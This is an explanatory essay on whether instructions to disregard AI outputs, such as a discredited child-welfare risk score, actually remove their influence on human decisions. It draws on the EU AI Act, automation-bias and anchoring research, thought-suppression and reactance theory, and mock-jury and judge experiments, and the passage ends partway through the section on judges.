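# Do instructions to disregard AI outputs reduce their influence on human decisions?

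## What disregarding an AI output means and how its influence is measured

People who use an AI system to help make a decision sometimes learn, before deciding, that an output they have seen is wrong, fake or unreliable. They may then be told to disregard it, which means deciding as if they had never seen it. Judges have long given jurors this instruction about improper evidence, and the same idea now applies to risk scores, diagnostic suggestions and machine-written summaries. Few experiments appear to have directly tested whether people can follow the instruction with AI outputs, so most of the evidence comes from similar situations, and its relevance depends on how similar they are.

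In a hypothetical case, a reviewer in a child welfare office has to rate how urgently a family needs a visit, from 0 to 100. Her screen shows an AI risk score of 85. Ten minutes later, a colleague phones to say that the software mixed up two families with the same surname and that the score belongs to neither. The reviewer, who still has the right family's file and still has to give a rating, enters 52.

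The reviewer's rating alone does not show whether she disregarded the score. Her rating is far below 85, and she may sincerely report that she put the number out of her mind. But she disregarded the score only if she gave the same rating she would have given with a blank screen, and nobody, including her, observed what that would have been. If it would have been 40, the score still influenced her even though she rejected it, perhaps because she had already read half the file looking for reasons for an 85.

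### Four kinds of message

The colleague's phone call is one of several messages a reviewer might receive about an AI output. These messages contain different information, so the sensible response differs between them.

| Message | Example | Sensible response to the 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard | "Decide as if you had never seen the score." | Give the rating that a blank screen would have produced |
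| Flag on one output | "This score came from the wrong file." | Work out whether anything in the score is still usable |
| General warning | "The system makes mistakes and can be biased." | Check the score harder, or give every score somewhat less weight |
| Origin label | "An AI system produced this score." | Depends on how good the reviewer thinks such systems are |

A reviewer who moves partway towards the AI's score of 85 after a general warning is acting reasonably, because most of the system's scores may be sound. It is an error to move the same way after being told "this score came from the wrong file". If people in an experiment still use AI outputs after a general warning, that is therefore little evidence about whether they could ignore a specific output they knew to be false.

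A reviewer may also see a flag on a score without any instruction, and then she has to decide for herself whether to disregard it. If she is told to disregard the score but sees no flag, she may suspect that the score was accurate and that someone wants it ignored for other reasons.

### The power to disregard in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses "disregard" in a looser sense. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Paragraph 4(d), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables overseers not to use them or "to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output", as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

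The power to disregard an AI output is a power over the decision. An overseer who replaces the AI's score of 85 with 52 or 40 has used that power, and does not have to show that the AI's score had no influence on the new score.

Paragraph 4(b) also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This awareness works like a general warning because it does not identify which outputs are wrong. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under the law.

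Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 14, which is in Section 2.

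### The three-group test

Since nobody can observe what a single reviewer would have done with a blank screen, experimenters have to compare groups. A clean test gives everyone the same family file and assigns people at random to one of three conditions:

- D0 is the average rating of people who never see the AI output.
- D1 is the average rating of people who see it and receive no instruction.
- D2 is the average rating of people who see it and then receive an instruction to disregard it.

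Two quantities follow.

Residual influence = D2 − D0

Share of influence removed = (D1 − D2) / (D1 − D0)

Suppose the average rating is 40 without the AI score, 60 with it, and 52 with both the score and an instruction to disregard it. The score raised ratings by 20 points, and the instruction lowered them by 8. The share of influence removed is 8/20, or 40%, and the residual influence is 12 points. The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no decisions, using the percentage of people who say yes.

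Calculating both numbers requires all three groups. Without D0, an experimenter would see 60 fall to 52 and could report that the instruction had an effect, but could not tell how far 52 still was from the target. Without D1, the experimenter would see the residual of 12 but could not tell whether the instruction had achieved anything, because the score might never have moved anyone by more than 12 points.

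The share can exceed 100%. If people in the third group averaged 34, the formula would give 26/20, or 130%, with a residual of −6. This is overcorrection, where people adjust so far away from the output that their average ends up lower than if they had never seen it. The output is still influencing their decisions, but in the opposite direction, even though the instruction can look very successful. A negative share means that the instruction pushed people further towards the output.

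When D1 equals D0, there was no influence to remove, and the share is undefined because the formula divides by zero. When D1 and D0 are nearly equal, the result can be more misleading because the formula still produces a number. If D0 is 40 and D1 is 41, a chance change of one point in D2 shifts the share by 100 percentage points. In such cases, only the residual, with its margin of error, is useful.

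Averages can also make an instruction look more effective than it was. If half the people in the third group settle on 50 and the other half overcorrect to 30, the average is 40 and the residual is zero, even though none of them gave the rating they would have given without seeing the AI output. Studies therefore need to report the spread of the answers alongside the average.

### Weight of advice

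Research on advice-taking uses a different measure, one that follows a single person through two judgments. She makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that she moves:

Weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 20, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 36, she has moved 16 of the 40 points toward the advice, so its weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she did not move, and a weight of 1 means that she fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means that she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means that she moved past it.

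*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula's drawbacks. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect. One alternative divides the distance moved from the first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the movement. If the person in the example had moved away from the advice, from 20 to 10, the ordinary weight would be −0.25, but the normalised version would be about 0.17, which looks like a small move toward the advice.

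The measure uses each person's own first estimate as the comparison, so she must commit to that estimate before she sees the AI output, a procedure known as judge-first order. Many people at work see the output first. People also revise their estimates on a second look for reasons unrelated to advice, so a weight above zero does not by itself prove influence. A group that makes both estimates without seeing any advice would show how much estimates change anyway.

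### When following an AI output is a bias

Writers in this literature often conflate two recurring concepts, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias, defined above, leads people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to adopt a wrong output without checking it. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift towards a number or answer seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel provided no information about Africa, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error.

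An AI recommendation usually carries information about the right answer, unlike the random number from the wheel in the classic anchoring experiment. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) uses this point to dispute the interpretation of two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment, they then reversed eight of the AI's 36 test predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. In the second, workers who saw a weakened AI did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI on those cases, which they could not identify.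 The same workers did better than the unaided group on the cases the AI got right. In his reading, whatever made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation also made them less likely to follow a correct one.

Collins is right about those experiments, and a little algebra shows how far the argument extends. Suppose a person and an AI system make independent errors and neither leans high or low. The weight on the AI that gives the most accurate combined estimate is then

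person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the two are equally accurate the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is 20 points and the person's is 10, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2. It reaches zero only when the output says nothing about the case at hand. As far as accuracy goes, then, complete disregard is the right standard for an output with no usable information, and for no other. (Courts sometimes exclude informative evidence for the sake of fairness, which is a separate reason.)

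"Miscalculated" covers both possibilities. A score computed from another family's file has no bearing on this one, and the reviewer should give it no weight. If a programming error added ten points to every score, she should subtract ten and use the result. If one of thirty inputs was out of date, the score is probably still useful, and ignoring it entirely would make her decision worse. Experimenters studying disregarding must tell participants which of these situations they are in. Otherwise, a residual influence of 12 points could reflect either a failure to ignore the score or a reasonable guess that it was not wholly wrong.

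### How far AI outputs move experts without any instruction

How much influence an instruction would have to remove depends on how strongly AI outputs affect decisions without it. Rosbach and colleagues measured this effect with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than fifteen years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system's prediction on screen. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

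The normalised weight averaged 0.51, so final answers lay about midway between the experts' own first estimates and the AI's. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite a typical figure of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

The advice reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The harm appeared at a clinically important cut-off, the 25% of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of 560 aided decisions, an expert's estimate moved across this cut-off to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these decisions and overturned a correct judgment in 38. The study's automation bias rate of 7% is these 38 as a share of all aided decisions. It would be higher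 as a share of only the decisions in which the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Rosbach and colleagues also split the decisions by whether the AI's prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. In a regression that predicted the expert's final answer from both, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. They take the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor suggestions, even when they probably recognised them as poor. But the study did not measure whether experts recognised poor suggestions, and nobody told them which predictions were bad. Giving a weight of 0.30 to advice of doubtful quality might be sensible hedging.

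No group estimated the images twice without AI. Second estimates made without help would also have tracked the true percentages, so they would have tended to resemble the AI's predictions wherever those were accurate. Some of the 0.74, and probably some of the overall 0.51, would therefore have appeared even if the experts had never looked at the AI's predictions. The comparison between rushed and unhurried decisions is more reliable, though a countdown may also make people's own estimates less steady.

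Two experiments with physicians are closer to the case of the discredited score, because the participants received evidence that the AI was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

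In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how the AI had labelled them. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness out of 100 at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero for both. The label accounts for the gap of about 20 points between those two ratings, but the physicians also overrated the drug for reasons unrelated to the label, since they rated it at 47 even for patients the AI had marked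 as poor candidates.

Vinas and colleagues did not flag the labels as wrong or ask anyone to ignore them, and they had no group that treated patients without labels. In the terms of the three-group test, both experiments contain only D1. The researchers also concede that deference may have been reasonable, because the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no reason to suspect the system. The small samples support this. A typical physician in the first experiment saw about 27 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 with the other label, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points in recovery. Following the labels reduced the evidence further, because physicians gave the drug to nearly nine in ten "highly sensitive" patients and so had on average only three untreated ones to compare them with.

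## Why trying to ignore information can fail

Unlike the physicians who followed meaningless labels, the reviewer in the child welfare office has good reason to doubt her score, because a colleague has told her that the software mixed up this family with another. Suppose she believes the colleague and tries to disregard the score, but still enters 52, when she would have entered 40 without seeing it. Psychologists have several explanations for this kind of failure, but they developed them in experiments with arbitrary numbers, unwanted thoughts, corrected stories and courtroom testimony, so applying them to an AI output is reasoning by analogy.

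Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's 1994 article *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* gives the broadest account of why trying to ignore information can fail. It defines mental contamination as an unwanted judgment, feeling or action that arises from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the four conditions for avoiding it. A person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to correct it.

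### One flagged score and four conditions

The reviewer learned from the phone call that the score was wrong, but not how it had already affected her reading of the file. In the ten minutes before the call, she may have read a teacher's note that a child seemed tired on three mornings and taken it as a sign of neglect because the screen showed a score of 85. If so, she now remembers this as her own interpretation of a genuine note from the right file, and the call gives her no reason to reconsider it.

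Psychologists call this mix-up source confusion. Marks and Arkes (2010), in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, conclude from eight experiments that source confusion determines whether people succeed in disregarding what they know. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes that information is more likely to contaminate a judgment when its source resembles the source of the material being judged. If so, a machine-written paragraph among caseworkers' notes would be harder to disregard than a number in a coloured box.

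An instruction to ignore the score can also fail because the reviewer may not want to remove all of its influence from her rating. She might deliberately keep some of the increase it caused, because missing an endangered child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. She would also have to explain a rating far below the score if the family later came to harm.

The third condition, knowing the direction and size of the bias, is the hardest to meet. A simple equation shows why:

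Final rating = blank-screen rating + push from the score − correction

Suppose her blank-screen rating is 40 and the score raises it by 20, so she is inclined to enter 60. If she corrects by 8, she enters 52, and the score has still raised her rating by 12 points. To reach 40 she would have to subtract exactly 20, but she can observe only her inclination to enter 60, which would feel the same if her blank-screen rating were 55 and the score had added 5. Wilson and colleagues make the same point about Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, arguing that people who knew the wheel had influenced their estimate would still not know how much to correct it.

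A numerical rating easily meets the last condition, control over the response, because the reviewer can type any number. She has less control over other responses. She cannot subtract 20 points from a yes-or-no decision to visit, and whatever rating she enters, she may still feel alarmed about the mother, which could affect how she conducts the first interview.

A failure at any of these points can leave some influence in place, so warning people about a bias should have uneven results. Wilson and Brekke found this when they surveyed the experiments. According to their summary, quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, awareness eliminated the contamination in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. Because this account fits all of these results, it is of little use for predicting how well the reviewer will correct for the score. That depends on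 how the score affects her, and the possible mechanisms lead to different predictions.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. On this view, the reviewer starts at 85, finds it too high, moves down and stops too early. Quattrone and colleagues suggested that she stops at the edge of the range she finds plausible. If she finds anything between 25 and 50 plausible for this family, she stops near 50 when she starts at 85. Had the screen shown 5, she would have moved up and stopped near 25.

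Another explanation is that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. Wilson and colleagues describe a version by Chapman and Johnson, who called it confirmatory search. Strack and Mussweiler developed a similar idea, known as the selective-accessibility model, which Brewer and Chapman (2003) later borrowed from anchoring research for a different problem in judgment. The process has four steps:

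1. The reviewer considers whether 85 could be right for this family.
2. To find out, she looks for facts that would make it right, such as a missed clinic appointment or an earlier referral.
3. Those facts then come to mind more easily than reassuring ones.
4. When she forms her own rating, she relies on the facts that come to mind, so the rating is too high.

If this is what happened, the phone call came too late. It discredits the number, but she has no obvious reason to distrust the facts she recalls, since they are all true and come from the right file. The bias is only in which facts she remembers.

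An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking reviewers to list the facts that matter before they give a final rating. If reviewers adjust too little, their lists should resemble those of people who never saw the score, and getting them to work harder at the adjustment should reduce the score's remaining influence. If they recall selectively, their lists should favour facts that suggest danger. Trying harder to lower the number should then help little, but asking them to search the file for reassuring facts should help a good deal.

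Wilson and colleagues add that people can anchor on a number without being asked to compare it with the answer, provided they give it enough attention. They argue that this happens unintentionally and unconsciously. In their experiments, neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning beforehand eliminated the effect of an arbitrary number. These results are evidence that laziness isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show which of the two mechanisms is responsible, because a person who tries harder may search harder among the same one-sided facts.

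### Mental load

Two other theories give a central role to mental load, meaning anything that uses up attention, such as time pressure or a second task. One concerns how people form beliefs. The blog post *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who contrasted two views of belief. On the view he traced to Descartes, a person understands a claim before deciding whether to accept it. On the view he traced to Spinoza, she accepts the claim as soon as she understands it, and rejecting it takes a second, effortful step.

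The two views have the same result when people have time to think. When someone is tired or distracted, however, the first view implies that she is left undecided, and the second that she is left believing the claim. Gilbert's experiments supported the second view, because people under mental load had difficulty rejecting false statements. If the reviewer took the phone call while writing an urgent email about another family, she might hear and understand the correction without finishing the step of rejecting the original claim.

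The other theory, from Daniel Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), concerns attempts to keep something out of mind. Someone who tries not to think of a white bear, Wegner's standard example, begins two searches. One is a conscious, effortful search for something else to think about. The other automatically checks whether the white bear has returned, which keeps her sensitive to it. Together they normally keep the thought away. Under mental load, the effortful search falters, but the automatic check continues because it needs little capacity. Trying to avoid the thought then makes it come to mind more readily.

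*Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993) describes an experiment in which people recalled a happy or sad event and tried to improve or worsen their mood. Those with nothing else to do succeeded. Those who had to rehearse a nine-digit number at the same time reported that their mood had moved in the opposite direction. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes a similar reversal in a word-association task. Under time pressure, people blurted out a word more often when they were trying to suppress it than when they were told to concentrate on it.

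*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that trying to suppress a thought backfired during the attempt only when people were under mental load. Two earlier meta-analyses had found that people suppressing a thought had it less often during the attempt than people concentrating on it, but Wang and colleagues argued that these analyses had failed to separate studies with load from studies without it. After the attempt ended, the thought rebounded with or without load. A possible reason for the rebound is that whatever people used to distract themselves becomes a reminder. A reviewer who turned to the school records to take her mind off the 85 may find that the records bring it back when she writes up her reasons the next day.

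The standard thought-suppression experiments don't directly test instructions to disregard a risk score. Their comparison group concentrates on the thought, whereas such a test would need a comparison group that saw the score and received no instruction. The reviewer could also think about the 85 all afternoon without giving it weight, and still enter 40. An ironic process would raise her rating only if the returning thought affected her judgment through something else, such as anchoring. Wegner notes that ironic effects are often small, that experimenters often need artificial mental loads to produce them, and that people can suppress thoughts quite well when they have time and something absorbing to do.

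Where the theory applies, it predicts that if all reviewers work under the same heavy load, those told to put the score out of their minds will give ratings closer to 85 than those who saw it and received no instruction. In the three-group test, D2 would exceed D1 and the share of influence removed would be negative. If load only prevents people from adjusting far enough, D2 should rise towards D1 but not exceed it.

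If Gilbert is right, the timing of a distraction matters most. Distracting someone while they are trying to reject a piece of information should leave them more influenced by it, even if nobody has told them to disregard anything. Distracting them an hour later, after they have rejected it, should have much less effect.

The wording of an instruction might also matter. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary suppression from focused distraction, in which people get one specific thing to think about instead of the unwanted thought. This should reduce ironic effects. For the reviewer, "rate the family on the school and clinic records" might therefore work better than "forget the 85".

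### Reactance

An instruction can also backfire because the person resents it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) summarises Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, which holds that people are motivated to regain a freedom when someone threatens or reduces it. The reviewer sees weighing everything on her screen as part of her job, so when a manager orders her to ignore one item, she feels that the manager is restricting her judgment. The item becomes more attractive, and she gives it more attention or weight than she would have without the order.

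Reactance should therefore grow with the force of the order. The score should influence a reviewer more after "You must not under any circumstances take the score into account" than after "please leave the score out". A colleague who only reports the mix-up, without telling the reviewer what to do, should provoke no reactance. Sandberg and colleagues cite jury research in which strong admonitions provoked the most resistance.

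A forceful order might also make people try harder to suppress the thought, so an ironic process could produce the same result as reactance. Removing the mental load would help to separate the two explanations. A reviewer with plenty of time and only one file should be able to suppress the thought, but she would have just as much reason to resent the order. Letting her decide for herself to set the score aside should reduce reactance, because nobody has taken a choice away from her. It would do little to prevent an ironic process, since she would still be trying to keep the score out of mind.

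Reactance also depends on what the person values. If a manager forbids reviewers to use the software, a reviewer who has always distrusted it loses nothing, but one who relies on it every day may feel that the order undermines her way of working.

### Continued influence

The mechanisms described so far can operate even when the information is only a number. Continued influence is the effect that information keeps having on people's reasoning after they have understood a correction. It matters most when the information explains something. The usual explanation, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert discussed in a 1994 paper, is that people build a mental model of what caused what as they learn about an event. A correction removes one part of this model and may put nothing in its place. People often prefer a complete explanation that contains an error to one with a gap, so they keep using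 the discredited part.

Suppose the reviewer's screen gives two police call-outs for domestic violence in the past year as a reason for the 85. She uses them to explain why the child is tired at school and why the mother missed an appointment. Then her colleague phones to say that the call-outs concerned the other family. The correction leaves the tiredness and the missed appointment unexplained. Violence at home is still the only explanation she has thought of, so it may influence her rating even though she remembers the correction exactly.

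If this is the mechanism, a replacement explanation should help where a firmer denial would not. For example, her colleague might add that the family has a newborn who wakes everyone at night. The same mechanism would make an output with reasons harder to disregard than a score alone. This matters for AI systems that display the factors behind a score, because a plausible factor can become part of the user's own account of the case.

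An experiment that tests replacement explanations must also give the replacement fact to the group that never saw the AI output. News of a newborn is reassuring, so it may lower the reviewer's estimate of risk whether or not she saw the false call-outs. Without this comparison, the replacement could appear to remove the AI output's influence when it only lowered everyone's ratings.

Familiarity could also play a part, because corrections usually repeat the false detail and people tend to find familiar claims more believable. If familiarity were the main cause, a correction that mentioned the call-outs three times should work worse than one that mentioned them once, whereas the extra mentions would not change the size of a gap in a mental model.

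### Overcorrection

People who try to correct for an influence sometimes overcorrect. The clearest examples come from research on priming, in which one task brings an idea to mind before an apparently unrelated judgment. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Wilson and Brekke, in the passage quoted in *Overcoming Bias*, explain that the effect often reverses when people are made to realise that an arbitrary task put the idea in their minds, and they rate the stranger as less kind than normal. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) found such a reversal when they reminded people of the earlier task just before the judgment.

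With arbitrary numbers, people usually correct too little. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in people's naive theories, their everyday beliefs about what influences them and by how much. Most people can imagine that dwelling on kindness might affect how they see a stranger. Few believe that a random number could affect an unrelated estimate, so they see nothing to correct. Wilson and colleagues found that most participants in their experiments thought the number had hardly influenced them, even when its effect was substantial.

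Richard Petty and Duane Wegener made such beliefs central to what became known as the flexible correction model. In the equation above, the size of the correction depends on how large the person believes the push to be, which may be quite different from its true size. If the score raised a reviewer's rating by 20 points but she believes it raised it by 26, she will subtract 26 and enter 34. If the score had no effect but she believes it raised her rating by 10, she will enter 30, ten points below her blank-screen rating.

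People who try to ignore an AI output can even move their judgment towards it. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned the assumption that people always correct for a context by moving away from it. A person who thinks the context has pushed her judgment away from it should correct towards it. For example, a reviewer who worries that her dislike of scoring software makes her rate families too low might raise her rating towards the software's higher score.

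An experimenter could test this model by changing people's beliefs about an output's influence while keeping the output the same. One group could be told that risk scores typically move reviewers' ratings by 5 points, and another that they move them by 30. If naive theories control the correction, the second group should give lower ratings, even though both groups saw the same score of 85. Wilson and colleagues ran a similar test when they falsely told some participants that large numbers lower people's estimates. Those participants gave somewhat higher answers than participants who were told the truth, but both groups' answers still differed from those of people who had seen no number.

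*Overcoming Bias* says that economists would probably be more inclined to treat a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of human rationality. That would make sense if the errors were random and cancelled out. But if people habitually undercorrect for numbers and overcorrect for influences they find obvious, the errors are systematic, and an office that used only numerical scores would see mostly undercorrection.

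### Cannot and will not

Someone who sincerely tries to disregard an AI output can fail because of anchoring, ironic processes or mistaken corrections. A person may also choose to keep using the output because she believes that it is still informative or that ignoring it would have too serious a consequence. Sandberg and colleagues say that whether jurors cannot or will not disregard evidence is still debated, and that the distinction is irrelevant in legal practice. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because a reviewer who is unwilling to disregard an output may need a better reason to do so, while one who is unable to may need a procedure in which she never sees it.

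Varying the reason given for the order could help show whether the reviewer is unwilling to ignore the score or was anchored by it. If she is told that the score came from another family's file, she has grounds to think it worthless. If she is told instead that department policy does not allow scores in cases like this, she may still privately consider the 85 a good estimate. If she is unwilling to ignore the score because she finds it informative, she should use it much less after the first explanation than after the second. If it anchored her before the call, the explanation should make little difference.

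Sandberg and colleagues describe a jury experiment in which participants convicted more often when the judge excluded a wiretap as illegally obtained than when the judge excluded it as unreliable. They suggest that a substantive reason for disregarding evidence may weaken ironic processes and reactance. A simpler explanation is that participants knew an illegal recording can still be accurate.

If rejecting a claim takes work, as Gilbert argued, people who are able to reject it may still not do so when little is at stake. *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality* concludes that, for beliefs in general, the more effort it takes to reject one, the higher the stakes must be before people bother. A reviewer with thirty files on her desk may be able to reread one from the beginning, looking for what she missed while the AI's score of 85 was on her screen, but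 decide that she does not have the time.

Experimenters could help measure how much of the failure is unwillingness by offering a prize for matching the average rating of people who never saw the score. This gives a reviewer a reason to leave the score out even if she thinks it is accurate, whereas a prize for the most accurate rating would encourage her to use a score she still trusts. Any influence that disappears under the matching prize was probably within her control. If some remains even after a convincing explanation and enough time to reread the file, inability becomes the more likely cause.

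## Mock-jury and judge experiments on inadmissible evidence

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on instructions to disregard, most of them about trials. In a typical mock-jury experiment, volunteers read, hear or watch a fictional case and say whether they would convict. Some are also given inadmissible evidence, such as a secret recording, and a judge tells them to disregard it. These experiments test the instruction more directly than any other large body of research. But the evidence in them did not come from AI systems, and it was often credible.

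### The average result

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not, on average, fully remove the effect. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), the law professor David Sklansky quotes Steblay and colleagues' description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

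Excluded evidence influenced jurors more when the judge gave no reason for excluding it, or said it had been obtained illegally, than when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. Its influence was also smaller when jurors heard a general reminder at the end of the trial. Four tests in which jurors voted after discussing the case suggested that discussion might also help. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the pattern.

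Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence gained weight when a lawyer objected to it and the judge then allowed it. If the people in D1, the group that sees the information without an instruction to disregard it, hear the judge overrule an objection, the evidence may influence them more than if no one had objected. Comparison with that group would then make the instruction look more effective than it was.

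In one of the oldest experiments, reported by Dale Broeder in 1959, an instruction to disregard evidence backfired. Thirty mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000, and those that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. When the judge told juries to disregard the insurance, awards averaged $46,000. The share of influence removed would be −225%, but that figure means little because there were only about ten juries in each group, so a few generous ones could have produced the difference. The first group was also not a true D0, because learning that a driver has no insurance could itself lower an award.

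### Why the judge excluded the evidence

In the wiretap experiment mentioned earlier, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) varied the reason for excluding the evidence but kept the evidence the same. Students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The case against him was weak, but in some versions he made incriminating statements in a secretly recorded phone call. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) gives the conviction rates, from which the other two columns are calculated.

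| What the students learned about the recording | Found him guilty | Share of influence removed | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no recording | 24% | | |
| The judge allowed it over an objection | 79% | | |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% | 44% | 31 points |
| The judge excluded it because it was too inaudible to make out | 24% | 100% | 0 points |

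The group that heard about the missing warrant still convicted more than twice as often as the group that knew of no recording. Students told that the tape was inaudible matched the no-recording group on average, which makes it hard to argue that people simply cannot set such evidence aside. More likely, many in the warrant group believed the recording and were unwilling to ignore it. The 44% may be somewhat too high, because the 79% came from students who had heard the judge overrule an objection.

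Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, which Sklansky summarises, mock jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge explained the legal rule against it. They disregarded a previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation. The two experiments are compatible if a reason helps only when it makes the evidence less believable. A legal rule can exclude evidence without giving jurors a reason to doubt it.

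An experiment outside the courtroom comes closer to the reviewer's phone call about the mixed-up families. Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt (1994) had students rate how nice a teaching assistant was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who heard nothing bad about her gave an average of 9.33. Others heard something negative from a person secretly working with the experimenters, and their average was 6.58. When that person added "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", the average was 6.71, so the remark removed only about 5% of the influence. When the person said the story was about somebody else, the average rose to 8.09. This removed about 55% of the influence, but the average was still 1.24 points lower than among students who had heard nothing bad.

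In this experiment, the correction "It was someone else" removed only a little more than half of the influence. The reviewer's colleague told her almost exactly the same thing about the score of 85. Some students may have suspected that the speaker was covering up an indiscretion. A colleague reporting a software error has no such motive, so the reviewer has less reason to doubt the correction.

Another way to make people doubt evidence is to question why someone introduced it. Steven Fein and colleagues (1997) tried this in two studies. In one, mock jurors read a newspaper article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating information. In the other, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for bringing it up. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the verdicts in both studies were similar to those of people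 who had not been given the information.

The inadmissible testimony could still have influenced jurors even though the verdicts were similar. An accusation of bad faith can make jurors trust the rest of the prosecution's case less, and this could have offset the testimony's influence. An AI system has no motives to question, but the company that sells it does.

Unusual evidence can also be harder to ignore. In two later experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), the judge ruled an item of evidence inadmissible. Mock jurors ignored the item when it was neutral, but when it was unusual, they favoured conviction more than the control group did.

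### Judges

Courts often assume that judges can ignore inadmissible evidence that jurors cannot, because judges know the purpose of the exclusion rules and have practice applying them. Wistrich and colleagues tested this assumption with 265 judges at five judicial training conferences. They wrote seven cases, each with a control version and at least one version that added inadmissible information. Different judges read different versions of each case and then ruled on the same question.

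In the case about damages, a 31-year-old teacher lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, and the judges had to decide how much to award him for pain and suffering. In the scenario, they had also presided over failed settlement talks before the trial. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had offered in those talks to settle for $175,000, and were reminded that settlement discussions are not admissible evidence. Their average award was $612,000, compared with nearly $1.4 million from judges who saw no figure. In another version, a demand for $10 million raised awards significantly.

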